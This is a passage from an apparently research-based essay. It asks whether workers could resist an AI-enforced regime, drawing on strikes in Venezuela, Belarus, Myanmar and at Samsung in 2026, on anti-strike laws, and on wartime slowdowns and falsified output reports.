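The Venezuelan government had much less protection when staff at the state oil company, PDVSA, stopped work in December 2002. Many of the strikers were managers and engineers who objected to President Hugo Chávez's control of the company and wanted him out of office. By the end of the month, oil output had fallen to 25,000 barrels a day and exports had stopped, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA's credibility push bumps up against lingering concerns over more political unrest* (2003). Oil normally provided about half of the government's revenue. Estimates of total losses range from $16 billion to $20 billion.

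Chávez refused to yield because he would have lost power, and the army helped him restart the industry. The government fired more than 18,000 people, close to half of PDVSA's workforce. It replaced them with retirees, soldiers, students and local residents, and later hired 5,000 new employees, according to Hart Energy's *Venezuela fast tracks oil and people*. PDVSA also moved several hundred professionals out of its research division to fill gaps.

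Many manual workers had never left. In the western oilfields the company lost 97 percent of its executives and 73 percent of its technical professionals, but only 36 percent of its unionized workers. The substitutes could therefore work with experienced crews, which a regime would lack if operators and engineers walked out together.

Venezuela's oil output recovered faster than many analysts had expected, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* (February 2003). How far it recovered was disputed, and the lower figure for March comes from the Los Angeles Times (2003).

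| Date | Barrels a day | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 average | 3.1 million | US Energy Information Administration |
| End of 2002 | 25,000 | Oil & Gas Journal |
| February 2003 | 1.9 million | Venezuelan government |
| March 2003 | About 2 million | Strikers and independent analysts |
| March 2003 | About 3.1 million | PDVSA |
| Late 2003 | 2.6 million | Opposition leaders |
| 2005 average | 2.6 million | US Energy Information Administration |

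Even on the lower figures, the government had restored about two-thirds of output within four months of the strike's start. Restoring the rest was much harder. The US Government Accountability Office's *Energy Security* (2006) estimates that production from PDVSA's own fields fell from 2.4 million barrels a day in 2001 to 1.5 million in 2005, while foreign companies' output rose from 0.7 million to 1.1 million. Experts told the office that PDVSA declined partly because the firings had removed so many managers and technicians, and partly because it had spent too little on maintenance since the early 1990s.

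The strikers had expected a short dispute, and some refinery operators shut down their units without preparing them to stand idle for months. Asphalt then solidified in tanks and pipes. Almost a year later, one retiree who had come back to train new graduates was still working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. PDVSA refused to rehire the strikers and told its contractors not to employ them. Some went abroad, including an engineer who was working on Canada's oil sands in 2005 (Los Angeles Times, *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On*).

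How long a government takes to replace strikers therefore depends on how much of the old output it needs. Chávez could survive on two-thirds of the old oil output. An AI-enforced regime could probably also manage with badly run power stations, as long as they supplied its most important computers, but a badly run fab would be much less useful to it.

### Belarus in 2020

In Belarus the strikes never grew large enough to test the government's reserves. President Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80 percent of the vote in August 2020, and huge crowds protested that he had rigged the election. Workers stopped or slowed production at several state-owned companies, including the Minsk Tractor Works, the fertilizer maker Grodno Azot, and Belaruskali, which mined about a fifth of the world's potash. When Lukashenko visited a Minsk factory on August 17, workers shouted at him to leave.

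But the committed strikers were a minority at most plants, and managers kept production going. Police arrested the leaders of strike committees, and companies dismissed participants, including dozens at Grodno Azot. Most Belarusian employees have fixed-term contracts, many lasting only a year, so managers could also remove strikers by letting their contracts expire. The opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, who was in exile, called a general strike for October 26, but most large plants kept operating.

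The UN human rights office counted at least 37,000 detentions between May 2020 and May 2021, mostly of protesters rather than strikers. Russia supported Lukashenko with a $1.5 billion loan and an offer of police. The strikes never threatened the electricity supply, so they are little evidence of what power workers could have done, but they show how quickly a government can break up a strike whose leaders have to organize in public.

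### Myanmar since 2021

Far more power workers refused to work in Myanmar after the army seized control on February 1, 2021. They joined a mass strike by public employees known as the Civil Disobedience Movement. Local media estimated that 50 to 75 percent of the electricity ministry's staff joined, including nearly all junior staff at the two main dispatch centers, according to Asia Times' *When the lights go out in Myanmar* (2021). The whole country lost power on March 5 and again on March 31, and nobody explained why.

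The grid nevertheless kept running. In May 2021, three months into the strike, it reached a record peak load of 3,997 megawatts, according to the World Bank. This is evidence against the view that a dispatchers' strike would black out a country within a day. Una's estimate of 24 hours assumed that everyone had gone, but in Myanmar a quarter to a half of the ministry's staff seem to have stayed, enough to keep most of the system working.

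Myanmar's junta dismissed more than 4,400 power staff, according to the World Bank's *Myanmar Infrastructure Monitoring; Energy Sector* (2022). About half of the state oil and gas company's 7,000 employees joined the movement, and the junta dismissed about 2,000, according to FNV's *Myanmar Workers Rights Violation*. It may have kept the others because it could not do without them.

Peak generation later fell from 3,711 megawatts in early October 2021 to 2,665 in early March 2022, and homes in Yangon, the largest city, went without power for four or five hours a day. Part of this drop was seasonal, because nearly half of the country's generating capacity is hydropower and its reservoirs are much fuller after the autumn rains than in March. Understaffing and poor maintenance probably contributed, but so did fuel prices, armed attacks on the grid and the departure of foreign investors.

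Customers hurt the junta's finances more directly by not paying their bills. With thousands of meter readers and office staff on strike, the share of bills paid in Yangon and Mandalay fell from over 95 percent to under 5 percent. The junta responded by disconnecting people who didn't pay, including more than 900 households in Yangon in early November 2021. An AI-enforced regime could disconnect nonpayers automatically, or it might take the money from their bank accounts.

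Blacklists kept many of the strikers from finding other jobs or traveling, and 18 months after the coup many were in severe financial trouble, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Striking civil servants still face regime's wrath, 18 months on*. But the junta was still short of electricity. In January 2025 Yangon was getting power in four-hour blocks followed by eight-hour shutdowns, according to The Star's *Myanmar junta says rebel attacks and gas shortages worsen power crisis* (2025). In February 2026 the junta asked civil servants who had left five years earlier to return and promised to take them off the blacklists, according to Arab News' *Myanmar junta calls coup-protesting civil servants back to work* (2026). A month later it announced rotating power cuts that would last until at least June.

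Soldiers with rifles can control a city during a blackout, so Myanmar's generals could tolerate a failing grid for years. A regime that relied on drones and surveillance software would need steadier power, though only at its own sites.

### Making a strike illegal

Governments often shorten a strike by making it an offense to stay off work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labor standards, allows them to ban strikes in essential services, which it defines as those whose interruption would clearly and imminently threaten people's lives, safety or health. It also permits a temporary ban in an acute national emergency.

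The ILO counts electricity as an essential service, but not the production or distribution of oil. A government could therefore ban strikes by power station operators and still comply with international standards, but a ban at a refinery would violate them. Data centers are not on the ILO's list, though a government that ran hospitals and emergency calls through AI could argue that data centers should be added.

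Venezuela banned the oil strike on December 8, 2002, and eleven days later its Supreme Court ordered everyone back to work. The government then fired the strikers without the reviews that Venezuelan law required, according to Human Rights Watch's *Organized Labor*. The government called the strike an attempted coup. The ILO disagreed because the strikers also had demands about economic policy and how the oil company was run, but its ruling did not get them their jobs back. Three years later, the courts had still not heard roughly 80 percent of their appeals.

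A milder approach is to allow a strike but require enough people to stay at work to provide a minimum service. Venezuelan law permitted this, but the government did not do it. For an AI-enforced regime, a minimum service could mean power for the computers that do the enforcing. Workers could then strike legally only in ways that did not harm the regime.

Conscription puts strikers under military discipline or threat of prison. When Spanish air traffic controllers walked out in December 2010, the government declared a state of alarm and placed them under military authority, and flights resumed within about a day. During refinery strikes in October 2022, France ordered some fuel depot workers back to their posts. Those who refused faced up to six months in prison and a €10,000 fine. Such orders work best when the government knows exactly which workers it needs, as it would at a power station.

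Other governments have used ordinary employment law. In Myanmar, a department head warned an electricity ministry officer that she could be prosecuted under the law on civil servants if she went on strike. Belarus amended its labor code in 2021 to let employers fire people for urging others to strike, and in 2022 its courts dissolved the main independent unions.

British officials in the early 1980s had little faith in new laws against the miners. They thought the difficulty with mass picketing was enforcing the law, and that coal stocks would be more useful than new legislation. An AI-enforced regime might find enforcement much easier, since software that tracked every employee could issue a penalty as soon as someone failed to arrive at work.

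### Comparing many campaigns

A few well-known strikes can't show how often workers succeed in changing a government. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Countries were more likely to become democratic after movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes, and the finding was more robust for workers. But the study puts all industrial workers in one group, from power station operators to textile mill workers. Workers may also be more willing to join a movement when the government is already weak, which would make their contribution look larger than it was.

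*Manufacturing Dissent* (2016), by Charles Butcher and Isak Svensson, covers major resistance campaigns worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and protests in Africa from 1990 to 2009. Nonviolent campaigns were more likely to start in countries where manufacturing made up a larger share of GDP. Butcher and Svensson think this is because manufacturing creates large networks of people on whom the state depends economically. If they are right, the pattern may not survive automation, because a country full of robotic factories would have a high manufacturing share but very few factory workers.

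Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) covers campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. Of those that had ended, about 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. The success rate for nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s but has been below 34 percent since 2010. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population to 1.3 percent over the same period.

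Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to smaller movements that rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation. Governments have also become better at repression. These explanations may be connected, since people who expect to lose their jobs for striking may march on a day off instead.

All three studies count only the movements that formed, which could bias their success rates in either direction. Workers usually strike when they think they have a chance, so the strikes that happen probably succeed more often than strikes by an average group of workers would. Where repression keeps workers from ever trying, there is also no failed strike to count. But threats that succeed early leave little trace, as when British miners won in February 1981 before a national strike had begun. The success rates therefore can't be read as the odds for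 workers facing a well-prepared regime, and none of the governments in the data had automated its police.

### Why these governments survived

Train drivers and truckers supported the British miners' strike in 1972, but in 1984 some miners kept digging and power station staff kept working. Myanmar's grid also kept running with the staff who stayed, though a majority may have left. To succeed, strikers seem to need either nearly everyone who can do the job or control of a single point that the others can't work around, as the Ulster strikers had at the Ballylumford power station.

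What rulers stood to lose by conceding mattered as much as the lost energy. Heath could grant a raise and remain prime minister, at least for two more years. Chávez, Lukashenko and Myanmar's generals faced demands that they leave, and they accepted enormous losses to avoid it. Their soldiers and police also mostly obeyed them, unlike the shah's army and Milošević's police at the end. In both respects, an AI-enforced regime would probably resemble the governments that defeated strikes. Power station operators would have their best chance against it if almost all of them stopped work at the same time, at the sites that power the regime's computers, and asked for something the rulers could grant without falling.

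## The Samsung chip workers' dispute of 2026

Chip workers came close to testing their leverage in May 2026, when about 45,000 employees of South Korea's Samsung Electronics prepared to strike for 18 days. They won a very large bonus without striking. They were bargaining with a company over money, under a government that accepted their right to organize. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how much fab workers can threaten an employer than of whether they could restrain a dictator.

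### How the union grew

Samsung makes about a third of the world's DRAM and is one of only three producers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, according to Gioino (2026) in *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*. Demand from data centers raised its operating profit for the first quarter of 2026 to a record 57.2 trillion won ($38 billion), eight times as much as a year earlier.

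Samsung's workers compared themselves with those at SK Hynix, its main rival. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed to share 10 percent of its annual operating profit with its staff for ten years. Based on 2026 forecasts, that meant at least $460,000 each. Samsung capped bonuses at half of annual salary. Membership of its largest union rose from about 6,300 that September to over 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, said about 200 workers had moved to SK Hynix in four months, so Samsung risked losing engineers even without a strike.

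The union wanted 15 percent of operating profit every year, with no cap. Samsung offered about 13 percent, but only for 2026. On April 23 about 40,000 workers rallied at the company's Pyeongtaek complex. According to SamMobile (2026), the union claimed that output on the affected shift fell by 18 percent in memory and 58 percent in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Even if those figures are right, a single shift can't show how the fabs would have coped for 18 days, because faults build up over time.

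### What a strike might have cost

Forecasts of the damage differed by a factor of 25. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's critical union negotiations break down* gives JPMorgan's estimate and the higher of the union's two estimates. Asia Business Daily's *Academics Warn* and *"Customers Could Be Lost"* give the two professors' figures.

| Whose estimate | Loss in won | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | More than 4 trillion | Samsung's lost revenue over 18 days |
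| Song Heon-jae, University of Seoul | About 1 trillion a day | Stopped production |
| Kwon Seok-joon, Sungkyunkwan University | 10 to 17 trillion | Samsung's direct losses over 18 days |
| The union | 18 to 30 trillion | Total losses over 18 days |
| Prime Minister Kim Min-seok | Up to 100 trillion | Damage to the economy if Samsung had to scrap unfinished wafers |

The figure of 1 trillion won a day comes from observers' estimate that Samsung's operating profit was around 30 trillion won a month (Financial News, 2026). A loss that large would wipe out everything the company earned, including its profit on phones and televisions. But in the first quarter Samsung had earned about 0.64 trillion won a day. The prime minister's figure of 100 trillion won was about a third of the profit that forecasters expected Samsung to make in the whole year. An 18-day strike could hardly cost that much unless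 its effects lasted long afterward, for instance because customers moved to other suppliers.

The union accused officials of relying on the company's account and ignoring the union's counterarguments. It said earlier production slowdowns had been planned for maintenance and equipment checks (Tolomia, 2026, *South Korea's president is urging Samsung to reach a labor deal*). But the union had also publicized a loss of 1 trillion won a day when it wanted to appear threatening. Song thought both sides were hiding or exaggerating information, which can lead to a strike neither wants.

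### The court and the government

Samsung asked the Suwon District Court to restrict the strike and said about 7,000 people, roughly 9 percent of its 78,000 chip staff, had to stay on duty to keep its chip plants safe. On May 18 the court granted part of the request. It ordered the unions to keep fire protection, exhaust and drainage systems staffed as usual, and to continue the work that protects equipment and prevents wafers from spoiling. It also banned them from occupying production lines and other key facilities.

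The two sides disagreed about what "as usual" meant. The union's lawyers thought weekend staffing would be enough every day, so fewer than 7,000 people would have to work. The company replied that weekdays required weekday staffing, as Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Labor and Management Clash Over Court Injunction Interpretation* (2026) reports. Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026) reports that one lawyer thought the order effectively banned a strike, given how chips are made.

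The fines for disobeying the order were small. Each of the two main unions would have owed 100 million won (about $66,000) a day. Over 18 days that comes to $1.2 million per union, or about $16 for each member of the largest one. But obeying the order would have protected the unfinished wafers, and the most alarming forecast was based on their destruction. Samsung would then have lost production but avoided the worst of the damage.

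The government could also have stopped the strike. South Korean law lets the labor minister suspend a strike for 30 days if it endangers the economy, a power known as emergency arbitration. On May 17 the prime minister said he might have to use it. Chips made up 37 percent of the country's exports in April. But governments have rarely used emergency arbitration, and this one was friendly to unions. A few days earlier, the labor minister, Kim Young-hoon, had said the two sides should settle the dispute by talking.

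On May 20, the day before the strike, talks failed again. Kim began mediating in person around 4pm, and the two sides announced a deal about 90 minutes before the midnight deadline, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*. Of the 62,616 members who voted, nearly 74 percent approved the deal.

### What the workers won

Reports disagree on the bonus formula, partly because the deal contains two bonuses. Samsung kept its old bonus, still capped at half of annual salary, and added an uncapped one for chip staff worth 10.5 percent of operating profit. According to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Pay Semiconductor Special Bonuses for 10 Years* (2026), the two together come to an estimated 11.5 to 12 percent, so reports that give the higher figure include both.

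The new bonus lasts ten years, but Samsung owes it only in years when the chip division earns at least 200 trillion won, or 100 trillion from 2029. These thresholds come from Asia Business Daily's *Up to 600 Million Won for Semiconductors*. Financial News gives them as 20 and 10 trillion, which is less plausible because Samsung earned 57 trillion in one quarter.

Forty percent of the new bonus goes to all chip staff, and the other 60 percent goes to profitable units and to shared departments such as accounting. The table applies these rules to a profit of 300 trillion won, using headcounts from Asia Business Daily. It leaves out the old bonus, which would add about 50 million won for a memory worker who earns 100 million.

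| Group | Approximate headcount | New bonus per person for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 28,000 | 547 million won ($365,000) |
| Shared departments in the chip division | 30,000 | 432 million won ($288,000) |
| Loss-making chip units | 20,000 | 162 million won ($108,000) |
| Consumer electronics | 50,000 | 6 million won in shares ($4,000) |

Sobhan (2026) reports in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* that all 78,000 chip employees could expect about $370,000, but on these figures only the memory workers would get that much.

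For 2026 alone, the workers may have settled for a smaller share of profit than Samsung's one-time offer of 13 percent, but they gained a ten-year commitment. At a profit of 300 trillion won, the new bonus would cost 31.5 trillion won a year, more than most forecasts of the damage from the strike. But Samsung would have had to pay large bonuses anyway to keep its engineers from joining SK Hynix, and a refusal could have led to more strikes. Samsung also limited its risk, because it owes nothing under the new scheme in a poor year.

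As of early December 2026, nobody had received the new bonus. Samsung plans to pay it in its own shares in March or April 2027, but its shareholders must first approve this, as Park Ji-eun (2026) of the South Korean news site iNews24 explains. SK Hynix has promised its employees cash if its shareholders reject a similar plan, while Samsung has announced no alternative.

### The union after the deal

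The deal split the workforce. Consumer electronics staff resented getting 6 million won while some colleagues expected 600 million. A smaller union that represented many of them went to court, but judges refused in May to halt the largest union's bargaining and in June to suspend the agreement.

By June 4 the largest union had lost its majority status because its 58,270 members made up less than half of Samsung's 128,881 employees, according to Kim Si-so (2026) of the newspaper ETNews. Workers in the less profitable chip units were leaving too. The union restricted membership to chip staff in September. On December 1 it formally asked Samsung to bargain over 2027 and reported 53,595 members. According to Park's December report, the consumer staff's union, which had 31,235 members, sent its own request the same day and wanted to bargain jointly. Talks could begin in early January. Samsung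 now has seven unions.

The chip workers still cooperated to some extent. In October the largest union asked its members whether it should seek better bonuses for workers in loss-making chip units, which could reduce the share going to those in profitable ones. Of 33,256 voters, 26,947 said yes, according to Hwang Se-woong (2026) of iNews24. Memory workers cast 13,517 votes, so even if everyone else voted yes, at least 7,208 memory workers, or 53 percent of those who voted, must have done so too.

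The government and employers meanwhile began to push back. Samsung began reviewing its bonus system, and the labor ministry issued guidance that bonuses set as a percentage of profit can't be the subject of a labor dispute. Choi told a parliamentary hearing in October that companies and unions could still negotiate over such bonuses, Kwon Seo-a (2026) of iNews24 reports. If the ministry's view prevails, workers could lose the legal right to repeat the threat that won them the deal.

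### Disputes at other companies

Samsung's concession encouraged workers elsewhere. Employees of Kakao, which runs South Korea's largest messaging service, went on strike for the first time in June, and Hyundai Motor's assembly workers held a three-day partial strike in July. Hyundai's union sought up to 30 percent of profit. It also wanted protection against humanoid robots, declaring that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement," according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). A veto over robots could preserve workers' leverage longer than a bonus would. The published terms of the Samsung deal include nothing similar, although the company plans fabs that would run without people.

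Samsung's first strike, in the summer of 2024, had gone much worse for the workers. About 6,500 people joined at the start, the company said production continued normally, and the strikers went back to work without an agreement in less than four weeks. By 2026 the union was much larger, and customers were competing for every memory chip Samsung could make.

A dispute at Samsung Biologics, a drug maker in the same business group, suggests that a court order can help delay a strike. A five-day strike in May 2026 disrupted 23 batches of drugs and cost about 150 billion won ($100 million) in revenue, according to Jeon Da-wit (2026) of iNews24. The union planned a three-week strike for late October but postponed it after an appeals court banned industrial action in nine production processes. Before the postponement, only 1,514 of about 4,000 members had said they would take part, according to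 Lee Hyo-jeong (2026) of iNews24.

Workers outside the chip companies can also cause delays. In June a strike by South Korea's concrete truck drivers disrupted work on new fabs for Samsung and SK Hynix (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). These drivers can slow the industry's expansion without knowing anything about chips, but a finished fab can run without them.

TSMC, which makes most AI chips, has never faced a comparable threat. Its founder, Morris Chang, opposed unions, and its workers have no company union that could organize a mass strike, which under Taiwanese law only a union can call. Their position in the supply chain may give them more leverage than Samsung's workers have, because customers have fewer alternatives, but they are much less organized. But Samsung's largest union grew twelvefold in seven months, so workers can organize quickly once they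 share a grievance and are free to join a union.

### If the employer were a hostile regime

That freedom mattered throughout the dispute. Samsung asked the court to stop the union from using text messages, videos and banners to encourage people to strike, and the court refused. President Lee Jae-myung said publicly that labor rights deserved as much respect as management rights. An AI-enforced regime would probably have blocked the messages and arrested Choi long before 76,000 people joined.

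The workers also asked for something their employer could easily afford. They did not demand a change of government or ask Samsung to stop supplying a particular customer. They came closest to a wider demand in July, when 84 percent of respondents to a union survey opposed a plan for new chip plants in the southwestern region of Honam, according to the newspaper Edaily (2026). Even then, the survey questions were about transfers, working conditions and how the company would treat workers.

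A regime could also break a ten-year promise once production was safe. Samsung's workers can sue, and they can threaten another strike if the courts and the labor ministry allow it. Under a regime that controlled the courts, their only recourse would be another strike, if they could still organize one.

Holding out long enough would be an even greater problem for workers striking against a regime. An 18-day strike would have begun to cost Samsung money at once, because the company had already sold its entire 2026 output of the newest high-bandwidth memory. A regime with enough working servers could go without new chips for a year or more. It would be as vulnerable as Samsung only if it urgently needed to expand its computing, perhaps to keep up with a foreign rival. Even then, it could offer the bonus without the political rights, and a memory worker who expected $365,000 a year would have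 a strong reason to accept.

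## Slowdowns and covert sabotage under occupation and dictatorship

Under a dictatorship, organizing as openly as Samsung's union did can mean prison or death. People can still work slowly, pretend not to understand, make mistakes on purpose or report work they have not done. Workers in occupied Europe and the Soviet Union did all of these things, and sometimes survived because of them. How much these tactics hurt their rulers is much harder to establish.

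### Resistance without an organization

James C. Scott's *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989) pairs quiet acts with open ones that have the same aim. Soldiers can desert one by one or mutiny, and landless peasants can settle on an estate a few at a time or seize it as a crowd. The quiet version is slower but safer, and it needs no leaders, meetings or membership lists for the police to find. Scott thinks people often choose it because they know open defiance would be punished, so a lack of protest may show only how severe the repression is.

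Everyday resistance needs neighbors who keep quiet. Scott studied Malaysian villages where farmers owed the state a tenth of their rice as an Islamic tithe. They hid some of their land, delivered less than they had declared, and handed over damp rice mixed with straw and stones. In a local sample, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required, or under 2 percent of the harvest. Nobody rioted or petitioned, and the authorities had no organization to ban.

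The Malaysian authorities could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of people, but the ruling party needed rural votes. An AI-enforced regime might not need votes. Scott also argues that everyday resistance works best where supervision is hardest, and a few hundred technicians in a guarded building, with software logging their repairs, would be far easier to supervise than thousands of farmers scattered across a province.

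### Factories in occupied France

French carmakers were in a stronger position than most people under German rule because the German army wanted their trucks. Ford's French subsidiary, Ford SAF, had a new factory at Poissy, near Paris, and supplied the Germans from 1940 until the Liberation in 1944. After the war, the company claimed it had deliberately produced less than it could have. Talbot Imlay and Martin Horn investigate its conduct in *The Politics of Industrial Collaboration during World War II* (2014).

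Ford SAF had a strong motive to make this claim. In January 1945 the French government nationalized Renault for having worked for the Germans, while Ford SAF escaped prosecution. Ford SAF had also profited from the occupation, as Horn and Imlay recount, and The Nation reports that Ford's French business cooperated with the Germans until at least August 1942. A slowdown would have made more sense later in the occupation, when Germany was losing the war and needed French vehicles so badly that carmakers had considerable say over their terms of work. A manager who held back production at that point ran less risk and could expect credit for it after the Liberation. But having a motive to slow production doesn't show how many fewer trucks the Germans received.

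Citroën's president, Pierre-Jules Boulanger, refused to meet the German car designer Ferdinand Porsche and organized a go-slow in truck production, according to Best Selling Cars Blog. By the same account, Citroën still made 32,248 vehicles for the Germans, including 25,000 trucks, and only 2,052 for French customers, so 94 percent went to the occupier. A historian could estimate how many trucks the Germans lost to the go-slow only by knowing how many Citroën could have built with the steel, coal and staff it had.

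Peugeot delivered about 43,000 vehicles to the Germans between 1941 and 1944. In March 1943 a Volkswagen manager noted that Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, had given Volkswagen technical control of Peugeot (Lessmann 1990, *Industriebeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und Frankreich während der deutschen Besatzung 1940-1944*). An occupier that distrusts local managers can put its own engineers above them, if it has engineers to spare.

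Reinhard Heydrich, the SS leader who took charge of the German-occupied Czech lands in September 1941, declared martial law and had hundreds of people executed within months. He also raised food rations for arms workers, which suggests he did not expect fear alone to make them produce enough weapons.

### Forced laborers in Germany

Germany put about 13.5 million foreigners to work on its own territory during the war, at most 20 percent of them volunteers (Spoerer 2010, *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*). By August 1944, foreigners made up a fifth of the labor force (National WWII Museum, *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe*). The German war economy therefore depended on millions of people who had good reason to want Germany to lose.

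According to *Workplaces and Working Conditions*, an educational page on Nazi forced labor, officials worried about sabotage and often did not tell arms workers what they were making. Employers could accuse a worker of "labor contract violation," which covered almost any breach of the rules. Penalties ranged from a warning to imprisonment in a concentration camp.

The Gestapo also ran work education camps, where it usually held people for three to eight weeks in conditions much like those of a concentration camp. It then sent them back to their old jobs. Companies helped develop these camps because they got their workers back and expected the injured returnees to frighten the rest. An AI-enforced regime could punish a scarce engineer in the same way. It would lose the engineer's work for a few weeks instead of years, though it would still need someone to cover urgent repairs.

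Some prisoners sabotaged arms production anyway. At the Gustloff works at Buchenwald, they reduced the output of carbine barrels for months, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, which gives no figures. At Dachau, prisoners in the labor records office altered other inmates' listed skills, so that arms companies received people they first had to train. These clerks could do this because the camp relied on them for its paperwork.

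Skills gave some prisoners a little protection but no power to bargain. Spoerer (2002) explains in *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime* that prisoners on outdoor construction sites died at much higher rates than those in factories, partly because employers had trained the factory workers and could not replace them as easily. Spoerer estimates that 2.5 million of the 13.5 million foreign workers died in German custody. Most of the dead were concentration camp prisoners and Soviet prisoners of war.

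Officials could also stop a form of evasion without proving anyone's motives, by changing the rule for everyone once they saw a pattern. Many women from Poland and the Soviet Union deliberately became pregnant because Germany at first sent pregnant workers home. When the authorities noticed, in late 1942, they stopped sending them home and pressed or forced women to have abortions.

### False reports in Soviet camps and factories

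Soviet labor camps tied food to output. At one railway construction camp, prisoners who missed the daily norm received 300 grams of bread and those who met it received 600. Camps often calculated rations from the output of a whole work brigade, which gave prisoners a reason to push one another to work harder. In *Tukhta*, Welsh (2023) uses survivors' memoirs to show how prisoners responded with faked results, known in camp slang as *tukhta*.

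Fyodor Mochulsky, a free employee who managed prisoners at the railway camp, found them living in tents as winter set in. He reported that they were meeting the work norm when they were actually building themselves heated barracks. By his account, they still completed the month's planned track. When local officials discovered the deception, they reprimanded him but took no further action. His lie to the state may have increased output, because freezing prisoners would have built little track.

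Welsh's most elaborate example comes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. In the 1940s a prisoner named Vasily Vlasov set the work norms at a logging camp. One harsh winter the prisoners felled 60 percent of their norm, and Vlasov credited them with 125 percent so they would get enough to eat. Inspectors later found that 10,500 cubic yards of timber did not exist. Vlasov pointed out that the shortage could send the camp chief to jail, then wrote a report claiming the timber lay in a swamp and would cost more to move than it was worth. The administration wrote the timber off.

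Camp bosses exaggerated production on their own account too, as the Hoover Institution notes. So did managers outside the camps, often to earn bonuses. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) studied cases from the 1940s to the early 1960s. The false part of a report averaged 25 percent of the plan in cases that went to court and 22 percent in cases the Communist Party investigated. Officials probably pursued the most serious cases, so the typical lie was likely smaller.

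The penalties could be severe. Prosecutors charged 249 people between October 1946 and January 1947, and the courts convicted 242, sending most to prison and sentencing four to death. But these were very few prosecutions for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. Local party leaders often helped hide a shortfall because it would have reflected badly on them, and colleagues shunned people who reported it.

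In August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had completed its monthly plan, but it actually finished two weeks late. At the end of September, it reported completing 100.3 percent of that month's plan when 44 percent was still unfinished. It then won third prize in a national competition. An AI-enforced regime that received similar reports about its fuel or spare parts could overestimate how long its reserves would last, and discover the mistake only when its workers went on strike. Sensors would catch some false reports, but the regime would still need someone it trusted to install and check the sensors.

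Fear of the camps also affected people who were never sent to one. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) adapts an economic model in which Western workers work hard because they fear losing their jobs. In the Soviet version, workers fear imprisonment instead, so the state can get the same effort for lower pay and invest what it saves.

A regime with better monitoring could frighten its workers more without lengthening the sentence for slacking off. If a worker who slacks off has a 1 percent chance of getting ten years in a camp, the average penalty is about five weeks. At a 20 percent chance, it is two years.

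### The American sabotage manual

On January 17, 1944, the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency, issued the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* for people living under enemy rule. It was meant to encourage thousands of ordinary citizens to commit small acts that would together waste the enemy's materials and labor. These acts required no special equipment or contact with a resistance group. The agency's director, William Donovan, had parts of the manual declassified and spread through pamphlets, radio broadcasts and personal contact, according to the CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019).

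Some of the advice, such as working slowly or sending every decision to a large committee, is ordinary behavior in many peacetime offices. This made it fairly safe to follow, since a manager who sets up a committee has not obviously done anything wrong. It also made the damage nearly impossible to measure, and nobody seems to have done so. The CIA gives no estimate.

Atlas Obscura's *The Early Spy Manual That Turned Bad Middle Management* credits saboteurs trained by the manual with helping to win the war. This is doubtful, because the war in Europe had less than 16 months left when the manual appeared, and people in occupied countries had already been working slowly for years. Even a reliable count of the manual's readers would not show how many of them changed what they did.

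### How much of the shortfall was deliberate

Low output under occupation or dictatorship usually has several causes. Suppose a factory makes 60 trucks a day when its planners expected 100. If hunger, missing parts and unrealistic targets explain between 25 and 40 of the missing trucks, deliberate slowness explains at most 15 and perhaps none. Historians often know fairly well how many trucks were made but can only roughly estimate how much each cause contributed to the shortfall.

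Hunger probably explains much of the poor performance of forced laborers in Germany. By 1944, officials there had learned that better food and higher wages produced disproportionate gains in productivity. But these gains don't rule out resistance, because better-treated workers may also have had less desire to hold back.

A Dutch student sent to the Borsig arms works recalled that he and his fellow students produced 20 to 30 percent less than German workers. The managers tolerated this for a long time because they considered the students amateurs, and inexperience may have caused part of the shortfall. Measuring how much was deliberate would require comparing two groups with the same training, food and equipment but different loyalties, which wartime factories rarely had.

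People who described these events often had reasons to distort them. Companies that had supplied the Germans wanted to show that they had resisted. Former forced laborers faced accusations of collaboration when they got home, and many kept silent. Rulers also had reasons to see sabotage where there was none. At a Soviet camp in Kolyma where the hens were dying of vitamin deficiency, the woman in charge of them hid the deaths because reporting them could have led to a charge of "wrecking." A file of sabotage cases may therefore record a regime's suspicions rather than actual sabotage, and the people who resisted most successfully left no record.

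Motives could also be mixed. Welsh calls faked results in the camps a form of resistance, though the immediate aim was to survive. The factory managers Harrison describes produced similar false figures, but many of them wanted a bonus and did not oppose the state. The table compares the cases that have at least one number.

| Case | Reported shortfall | What the ruler still obtained | Other likely causes |
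|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian rice tithe | More than 80 percent of the tax | Less than a fifth of the tax | The ruling party wanted rural votes |
| Citroën in occupied France | Unknown | 32,248 vehicles | Wartime shortages |
| Dutch students at Borsig | 20 to 30 percent less than German workers | 70 to 80 percent of a German worker's output | Inexperience |
| Vlasov's logging camp | 40 percent of the norm | 60 percent of the norm | Hunger and a severe winter |
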